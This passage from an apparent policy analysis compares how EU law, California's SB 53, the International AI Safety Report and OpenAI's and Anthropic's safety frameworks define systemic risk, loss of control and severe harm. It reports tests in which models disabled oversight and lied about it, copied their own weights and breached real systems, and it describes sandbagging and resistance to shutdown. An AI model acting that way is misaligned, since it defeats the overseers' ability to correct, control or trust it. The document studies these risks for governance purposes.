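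A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, gives major accidents and harm to democratic processes as examples. The signatory must then consider information about similar models, past incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the Commission's AI Office has told it. To decide which of the listed risks are systemic, it applies the conditions of Article 3(65) and considers features that make a risk more likely to qualify, such as speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal.

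The four specified risks were a compromise. According to Hacker and colleagues, the negotiators disagreed about whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which are already happening but whose costs are harder for companies to predict. Discrimination ended up among the risks that a company must consider, but outside the four that it must always assess in full. A developer that concludes in good faith that discrimination by its model is not systemic can stop there, whereas it must fully assess the risk from biological weapons in every case. In practice, the open European definition comes with a short mandatory list, most of which resembles the risks covered by California law.

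For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the danger. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set and justified in its own framework. The framework must include "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger at which the developer has to add particular safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Article 3(65) does not specify how much harm is too much. Under the Code, each developer decides this, subject to review by the AI Office, which gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days.

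In the framework, the developer must also forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. SB 53 does not require this. A regulator who reads several of these forecasts would have some useful warning of when new dangers are likely to arrive, even if each company's estimate is rough.

All of this depends on tests that can detect the risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, checked against human judgments, to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code names. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions tested for a tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent for unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

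That result is limited evidence about developers' testing. Two of the six benchmarks, a general-knowledge exam and a test of social bias, supplied 89 percent of the questions, and neither was designed to detect loss of control. The study also did not cover developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. It does show that a company could not meet its duties with the best-known public benchmarks alone.

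### Serious incidents

The Act's reporting duty uses a much lower bar than its definition of systemic risk. As the Commission's site gave the text in May 2026, Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
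- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for a serious incident under the EU AI Act, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a danger to more than 50 people. The Act also counts breaches of fundamental rights, which the state laws do not. If a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, that could be a serious incident even though nobody was hurt.

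The definition is awkward to apply to model developers because it refers to AI *systems*, the finished products, which another company often runs. The developer may learn late, or never, that its model contributed to a death in a hospital, for example. According to the Code's preamble, the relevant information is often scattered and may be gone by the time a developer hears of an incident, so signatories agree to collect it in advance.

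The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first report. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control, which the Act's definition would cover only if harm followed. The ten-day deadline for deaths is shorter than California's usual 15 days but longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

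The rules on near misses are weaker. In a comparison with SB 53, summarized by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and others found no duty to report them. The Code requires a developer to consider near misses when it identifies risks, and a near miss can oblige it to review its whole framework, but the information mostly stays inside the company.

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains incident reports for high-risk systems only. The Commission has published a separate template for general-purpose models, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. Filing the template is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a company that feared liability would have an incentive to conclude that its model did not cause the incident.

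### Systemic risk in finance and platform law

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking. In the 1930s, the failure of one local bank could lead depositors to withdraw their money from others, and economists came to use the term for the danger that a whole system, rather than one part of it, breaks down. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the EU adopted a version of this idea in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the EU's financial system. The regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the single market and the wider economy.

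Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act lost the main point of systemic risk when it tied the concept to the abilities of individual models. In finance, systemic risk comes from the connections between institutions. Suppose that 30 banks use trading models from different developers, all trained on similar data, and every model sells the same bonds on the same morning. The banks could bring down the market even though no model malfunctioned and no single model would have done much harm alone. Article 55 has each developer assess its own models, so all of them could easily miss this risk.

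The AI Act does cover the reverse case, a poison attack made possible by a single model, which could kill thousands without any system breaking down. A law can give "systemic risk" a different meaning from the one used in banking, and European legislators were plainly writing about large-scale danger. The Act's omission of connections between models is a more serious problem than its borrowed term, because it leaves no one clearly responsible for assessing a real kind of disaster.

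The closer comparison is with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its systemic risk rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it does not define systemic risk. Article 34 lists what the companies must assess: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections, public debate and public security, and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors. A platform stays covered as long as it has enough users, however old its technology. Hacker and colleagues prefer this approach to the AI Act's, under which a model can drop out of the "most advanced" group even though just as many people use it for the same things.

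This "moving target problem" is real in the definition, but the target moves more slowly in practice because the 10^25 presumption does not change automatically. A model above that threshold stays presumptively covered until its developer wins an exemption or the Commission raises the threshold.

Hacker and colleagues' other main objection is to the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market, because large-scale discrimination and false information can do great damage that is hard to express in economic terms. One defense of the requirement is that the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows the EU to harmonize rules for the single market, but the Digital Services Act rests on the same article and has no market test, which weakens the defense considerably. They propose deleting the requirement from Article 3(65). Until then, they want official guidance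 to make clear that the "market" includes the legal order around it, including fundamental rights.

Their own examples show less of a problem with the market test than this criticism suggests. They find that large-scale discrimination meets the test, because biased hiring and lending distort the labor and credit markets, and that the environmental damage from training and running models meets it too. Only false statements by models might fall outside the definition, because of the separate requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. Removing the market test would make the definition clearer, while loosening the specificity requirement would change which risks it covers.

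Hacker and colleagues accept limiting Article 55 to certain companies, since lawmakers may want to spare small developers or concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of danger. They object that the Act builds this limit into its definition of risk, as though weaker models could not cause large-scale harm. One of their counterexamples is "nudification", the use of ordinary image models to turn photographs of real people into sexual images.

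The systemic risk rules fitted that widespread harm poorly, so European lawmakers have since named it in the statute, as California would have had to do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law behind the July amendments, bans AI systems that generate such images without the person's consent, if that is their purpose or if their makers have failed to take reasonable precautions. The ban applies regardless of how much computation went into the model.

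## "Loss of control" in the International AI Safety Report and the EU code

Loss of control is one of four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess in any model with systemic risk, along with weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The other three have obvious victims, but loss of control might not harm anyone. For example, a model could copy itself onto servers that its developer can't reach and then do nothing harmful for years. California's SB 53 would treat that escape as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably lead to harm above the law's thresholds, whereas the Code lists loss of control as a risk in its own right.

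Their choice fits the view that losing control of a powerful AI system is itself a catastrophe, regardless of how many people die. Most remedies for a dangerous product depend on someone being able to intervene. A carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes, and a hospital can unplug a faulty scanner. If nobody can correct an AI system or switch it off, an early absence of deaths is little reassurance, because nobody will be able to intervene if the system causes harm later.

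Researchers disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, credit Francesca Gomez with the view that it is, alongside death and financial loss. On this view the harm is psychological, and people should prevent it regardless of any other consequences. More commonly, researchers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. The psychological argument is a weak basis for a law, since people who never learn that a system has escaped will feel no distress. The hazard argument is stronger, and it justifies much the same duties, because people should fix a hazard, such as a gas leak, before it causes harm.

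### The International AI Safety Report's definition

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the project to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to a panel that advises the team. The published list of nominators for the second edition includes China, the EU and the UN but not the United States. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations, so their definition of loss of control is expert opinion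 and creates no legal duties.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined a loss-of-control scenario as one in which at least one general-purpose AI system ends up outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition's section on loss of control replaces that phrase with the condition that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", but its glossary keeps the old wording.

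The 2025 wording depends on whether people know how to regain control, while the 2026 wording depends on how hard or expensive regaining it would be. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might start running on a hundred rented servers on Monday, and its engineers might not discover until Thursday that canceling one account shuts it down everywhere. The 2025 wording would arguably apply for those three days, because the engineers had no clear path to regaining control. The 2026 wording would never apply, because canceling the account was easy. The 2026 wording is therefore harder to use during an incident, when nobody yet knows how hard or expensive regaining control will be. But it clearly covers an escape that people know how to end only at ruinous expense, which the 2025 wording may not.

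Bengio and colleagues put no figure on "extremely costly", but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), which builds an emergency plan on their definition, gives some idea of the scale. At the most serious of its three levels, governments would shut down power infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher also argues that people can affect whether recovery is impossible or only costly. For example, an otherwise impossible recovery might become possible, though expensive, if operators could physically cut the power that an escaped system depends on. The same escape could therefore be classified either way, depending on how well a country had prepared.

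An irreversible loss of control is not always catastrophic, which is a difficulty for the view that losing control is a disaster in itself. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition because he thinks it limits the term to catastrophic and existential dangers, but he adds in a footnote that some of the worst cases it covers may not lead to either. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which preceded the first full edition, likewise called an irreversible loss of control of some systems "not necessarily catastrophic".

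The 2026 section deals only with "active" loss of control, in which an AI system's own behavior undermines human control over it. The glossary separately defines passive loss of control, in which society relies so heavily on AI for decisions that people stop exercising control. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires capabilities, propensity and opportunity together. The system must have capabilities such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself, and a propensity to use them harmfully. It must also be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to cloud computing and permission to run code.

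### The Code of Practice's definition

The Code's definition covers the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Barrett and colleagues quote the wording in full, including eight possible sources of these risks:

- misalignment, meaning a conflict between the model's behavior and human intent or values
- self-reasoning
- self-replication
- self-improvement
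- deception
- resistance to having its goals changed
- power-seeking behavior
- creating or improving AI models or systems autonomously

Bengio also chaired one of the three working groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter, but the Code's definition of loss of control differs from the International AI Safety Report's in ways that matter to companies.

The Code's definition has no condition about regaining control, so a model that kept running for an afternoon despite repeated shutdown commands could count as a loss of control. The 2026 definition would exclude this case, because people would only have to wait until evening to regain control. The word "reliably" broadens the Code's definition further, since a shutdown command that works 19 times out of 20 is arguably unreliable.

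Neither definition requires anyone to be harmed, but the Code's rules of interpretation make harm relevant. In the text that the European Commission published, signatories agree to resolve doubts about the list of risks by looking to the AI Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, which depend on the probability and severity of harm and on a significant impact on the EU market. A company could therefore argue that a brief loss of control over a model without access to anything important falls outside the Code's category.

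Losing control of a single AI is enough to meet either definition, but the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) refers to "one or more" AI *systems*, whereas the Code refers to a *model*, which may run in thousands of systems at once. The difference matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible. Nobody can shut down every copy, so on a literal reading any open-weight model already meets the Code's definition. The drafters can't have meant that, and the rules of interpretation would probably exclude it. The Report's definition avoids the problem because each person who runs a copy can still switch it off. It also excludes a stolen model that does what the thief wants, since somebody still controls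 it.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a scenario, which either happens or doesn't, and discusses its likelihood separately. The Code defines it as a risk, which a company has to estimate while everything is still working normally. The Code's list of risk sources helps because a developer can test before release whether a model deceives its overseers or can copy itself. But the list doesn't specify how much deception is too much, which the Code leaves to the criteria in each developer's own framework.

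### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus that policymakers could use. Some definitions cover only systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill in the US Senate appears to include any system that acts contrary to its instructions. Some definitions concern a loss of control and others a loss of oversight, which differ because a guard can watch a burglary on a screen without being able to stop it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticizes the EU's AI Act for relying on human oversight without clearly defining what that oversight requires, and argues that the Code does not fill the gap.

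Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They rank events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and it stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use for national-level events. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

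They drew the boundaries by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature on scales from 0 to 100, using economic impact as a proxy. They describe the scales as arbitrary and do not claim that the boundaries are exact. The degrees are a sensible way to sort incidents and would stop officials from using the same term for a deleted file and the end of humanity.

However, this approach largely abandons the idea that losing control is a catastrophe regardless of how many people die. An escaped system that nobody can ever stop but that does no damage does not clearly fit any of the three degrees, because it is too persistent to be a deviation and too harmless to be either of the others. A future in which people survive but no longer decide anything does not clearly fit either, because Stix and colleagues left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, which they considered too uncertain.

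### What aviation and nuclear safety can add

Other industries have long used the phrase "loss of control," but Stix and colleagues reviewed these uses and concluded that the meanings were too varied to settle what the term should mean for AI. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command a drone. In the nuclear industry it covers both runaway chain reactions like the one at Chernobyl and the loss of licensed radioactive material. Car safety regulators use it for a skid that takes a car off the driver's intended path.

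Aviation is a useful comparison. A pilot who loses control of a plane at 30,000 feet and recovers it at 10,000 has still lost control, even though the loss was temporary and nobody died. This is close to the Code's approach and far from the International AI Safety Report's. Chernobyl, where regaining control was enormously expensive, better matches the Report's 2026 definition.

Barrett and colleagues apply a safety-engineering method called STAMP, which treats a machine or an organization as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits. Control has failed whenever the process leaves those limits. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or economic collapse, and then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They can therefore record a loss of control with no casualties. The method also works when no AI system is resisting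 anyone, because an organization can be unsafe even if each of its parts, including its AI, does exactly what its designers intended.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses related methods to study an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. Under its definition, people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit is a useful addition because a working off switch can't prevent the damage if the company's monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a problem and the agent can do the damage in two.

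They also checked whether developers' public documents and the law made clear who was responsible for keeping control. They found nobody named as having authority to pause or restrict an agent, for example, or as responsible for incident reports. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately. The study also modeled a typical developer from public sources rather than any real one, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts might list different hazards. Still, a regulator could ask any company who can pause its system and how quickly.

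### Three cases

In the first of three invented cases, an agent deletes a test database against instructions, and engineers restore it within an hour. In the second, an agent spreads through a large cloud network, and its operators can remove it only by shutting down the network for two weeks, which costs $20 billion but hurts nobody. In the third, an agent survives on scattered machines and nobody can ever completely remove it, but it does no damage.

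| Definition | Deleted database | Closed cloud network | Harmless survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No | Doubtful, as the way to regain control is clear | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if people could not reliably have stopped the agent | Yes | Yes, unless the lack of harm rules it out |
| Three degrees | Deviation | Bounded | No clear place |
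| Safety engineering (STAMP) | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree most about the closed cloud network, which is the only case with a large and measurable cost. They disagree most about the deleted database, which is the kind of incident companies are likely to see most often.

### Is the term too elastic or too speculative for law?

"Loss of control" can cover both a deleted database and human extinction, which makes it a poor basis for a legal duty. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over minor incidents and make the real threat seem remote. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the Code defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

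Aviation regulators can work with several meanings of "loss of control" because a particular rule can specify the one it needs, and AI laws could do the same. The Code does this in part. It names three abilities that people must keep, all of which a company can test, but it does not say what counts as "reliably". A time limit like the one Carlucci and colleagues use would help. The term's elasticity therefore calls for more careful drafting, but it is a weak reason to leave loss of control out of the law.

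The objection that loss of control is speculative is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider the extreme scenarios implausible because they think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Carlucci and colleagues note that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control, so analysts can't estimate its probability from past cases as they can with cyberattacks. Legislators need to know when a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues write that this remains difficult to say.

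But evidence is growing of the behavior that would come before such a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. These situations were artificial, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents still could not work on their own long enough to cause a loss of control. Schwab and colleagues report that by July, however, developers had disclosed that agents had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The same month, Casper and Mindermann, writing for a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, called such control-undermining behavior an early warning of loss of control and a major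 practical obstacle to safety testing.

Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter have accepted that they must act on incomplete evidence. Under its precautionary principle, they consider the likely course of AI research when they identify risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This is a reasonable basis for a duty to test and prepare, though a ban on releasing a model would need stronger evidence. Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. Casper and Mindermann point out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand or verify the result. A company in that position might not know whether it could still reliably direct its own model.

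## "Severe harm" in AI developers' own safety frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and the state laws let each large developer set the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. In practice, much therefore depends on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. Other developers followed, many after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

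Developers have a reasonable case for doing this work themselves. They have a model before anyone else does, and they can test it with its safeguards switched off and look inside it while it runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. An outside regulator would struggle to match that. Although nobody can check before release whether a model will contribute to 5,000 deaths, a company can check whether it helps a biology student complete a laboratory step that students usually fail.

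But the tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Test results can also mislead because of "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI plans to respond by designing tests that overcome sandbagging or by assuming that the model's capabilities match a cautious upper estimate.

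### The harm each company wants to prevent

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms. OpenAI does not give exact thresholds, but "thousands" presumably starts at about 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at about $200 billion. This imprecision matters little in a planning document, since nobody has to prove the toll in court.

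Size alone does not put a danger on OpenAI's main list. The company tracks a type of capability most closely only if it meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm could reach the severe level.
- The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could have achieved it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
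- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI drew these conditions partly from a framework by Meta. The second condition is awkward because a danger that nobody knows how to test for stays off the main list, however large the danger is. That list covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, in a lower group called "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track in the same way. SB 53 gives nuclear weapons and escape from control the same standing as biological weapons, so OpenAI's framework differs from the statute in the causes it emphasizes as well as in its numerical thresholds.

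Anthropic's policy defines "catastrophic risk" without numbers. The term has its "plain meaning" and refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This avoids arbitrary cutoffs, but an outsider can't tell whether an attack that killed 10,000 people would count. The policy does indicate a scale for novel chemical and biological weapons, where the threshold concerns events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which means millions of deaths.

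Another of Anthropic's thresholds measures harm as a change in probability. It applies to AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic has in mind a model used widely inside an AI company, which might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety, though nobody would be hurt at the time. SB 53 could cover such a model only if its developer could foresee the later disaster and that disaster arose from a single incident with a cause listed in the law.

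| Document | Term | People | Money | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Statute |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | The company's own policy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion in property | Written to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code |
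| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number | The company's own policy |

Anthropic's definition also matters less than it used to, because the company has changed the commitments tied to it. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under that promise, the meaning of "catastrophic" could determine whether the company had to pause.

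Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated Anthropic's plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore lists what it expects to do regardless of its competitors, and more ambitious measures for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It has promised to try to stay in line with those measures where it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

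The argument about competitors is serious, but outsiders can hold a company to a promise to stop at a defined point much more easily than to a recommendation that depends on what rivals do. Anthropic has partly replaced its promise with disclosure. It now publishes Risk Reports that weigh the dangers of its models against their benefits, and it aims to have credible outsiders review them.

Company policies are at least easy to correct, whereas a legislature would probably need a new bill to clarify a definition. After readers pointed out unclear language about automated AI research in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) published a clearer definition on April 2, a little over five weeks later.

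### From harm to test to safeguard

OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical weapons shows how a developer can turn a definition of harm into a rule that engineers can apply. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known pathogen or chemical agent. A lack of expertise now stops most people from carrying one out, and OpenAI is concerned that a model could remove that barrier. It therefore describes the level of help at which the barrier starts to weaken.

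OpenAI calls this level "High". A model reaches it if it can give novices, people with only a basic technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model's help with what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed year is a sensible precaution, because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, every new model might seem to add little even as the total danger grew.

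OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that repeats this threshold, describes how the company tests for it. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. It sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached the threshold. The abilities that mark this level include giving a non-specialist accurate, detailed information of the kind an expert would provide, and solving problems that come up along the way. A low score can help rule out danger, but because a high score doesn't prove it, OpenAI also considers attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior, and sometimes more expensive tests by outside organizations. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

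OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject its recommendations. Once a model counts as High, OpenAI requires security controls strong enough to protect it, and safeguards against misuse before the model is released outside the company.

OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths, to choose which capabilities to track. From then on, the capability threshold determines what the company must do, and nobody has to estimate how many people the novice would kill to apply this test.

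A higher level, "Critical", applies if a model could help an expert develop a novel agent as dangerous as those in the US government's top category of biological threats, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI estimates that the first capability could lead to millions of deaths. It would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

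Anthropic's thresholds are similar. One applies to models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards include automated filters on the model's conversations, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. A second threshold applies to models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists worldwide who can design novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one.

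Thresholds for AI that improves AI are tied less directly to harm. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is whether a model has produced a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Anthropic looks for signs that AI has doubled the rate of progress. Neither measure refers to casualties. OpenAI describes the danger as new risks appearing faster than the company could find and control them.

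### The first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

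In between, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. It also restricted work on Astra to computing environments that met stricter security standards, which left many projects waiting. This is good evidence for the developers' case, because a company acted on a capability before anyone had suffered the harm its threshold was meant to prevent.

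It also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it had not specified them in advance. It defined many of the new security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while some Astra training and testing was running under them. It is debatable whether this counted as a halt. The promise allowed work to resume as soon as the safeguards existed, but this meant that OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming while under pressure to resume.

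In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching levels that it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. But the article does not announce a new version of the framework, and none appears among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* page. The April 2025 version, with its definition of severe harm, therefore still seems to be in force.

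### Fifty casualties against thousands

If "thousands" starts at 2,000, OpenAI's casualty threshold is 40 times SB 53's. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, its financial threshold is 200 times SB 53's. OpenAI also counts economic damage in general, which should include lost sales and wages that SB 53's property-damage test may leave out.

OpenAI's definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A year of separate attacks that together killed 3,000 people would meet it, even if no single attack killed more than 50. But OpenAI's fifth condition for tracking a capability, that the harm be immediate or beyond remedy, could still exclude some capabilities whose harms build slowly.

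The gap matters because SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text archived by AGORA. The framework consists of protocols for managing *catastrophic risks*, and the developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose one. The act defines "catastrophic risk", so a company can't substitute its own meaning. If a model could attack a hospital network without supervision, and the worst foreseeable result was 300 deaths, the law would treat this as a catastrophic risk. A company whose only framework dealt with thousands of deaths might have no threshold for it, and the attorney general could argue that the company had not written the framework the law requires.

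A company could also violate SB 53 by using its own definition in public, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that the model in this example posed "no catastrophic risk", the statement might be true under the company's definition but false under the statute's. The act protects reasonable statements made in good faith, which would help a company that had published its own definition prominently, but avoiding the conflict between definitions would be safer.

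In practice the gap is narrower than a factor of 40 suggests, because a model that can teach a novice to make a known pathogen is dangerous whether the worst case is 60 deaths or 60,000. The gap is more worrying for chemical weapons. OpenAI concentrates on biological tests and uses the results to judge chemical dangers too, reasoning that biological weapons could do more harm. That priority is sound for a company trying to prevent thousands of deaths, but a chemical attack in a crowded building deserves closer attention under a law concerned with more than 50. A model's biology score might not be a good measure of its skill in chemistry.

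### Separate documents for compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic have both dealt with the mismatch by keeping their own policies and writing separate documents for the law. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses separate compliance frameworks for laws, such as SB 53, that define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophic risk differently.

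The Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic risk" to mean both catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 and systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Its loss-of-control category combines the Code's wording, about people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, with SB 53's list of crimes by an unsupervised model.

OpenAI's summary of the harm threshold refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and omits serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts. The omission probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including" and states elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. Still, a safety team that worked from the summary could leave out attacks that mostly injure people.

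OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for every type of risk except harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory. Its middle and top tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. So OpenAI adopted a much lower threshold for harm but left its capability thresholds where they were. That is reasonable if those thresholds were already low enough to cover a model that could contribute to 51 casualties.

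For novices they probably were, but for experts this is less certain. The lowest tier includes models that give experts a minor advantage, and one of OpenAI's examples is step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The chemist who could have made a nerve agent alone might finish three weeks sooner with a model's help. OpenAI could place that model in its lowest tier, while a prosecutor could argue that its expert-level help contributed materially to the deaths. OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capabilities, so a model in the lowest tier may still have some. But the company would get little warning from the tier that SB 53 might apply.

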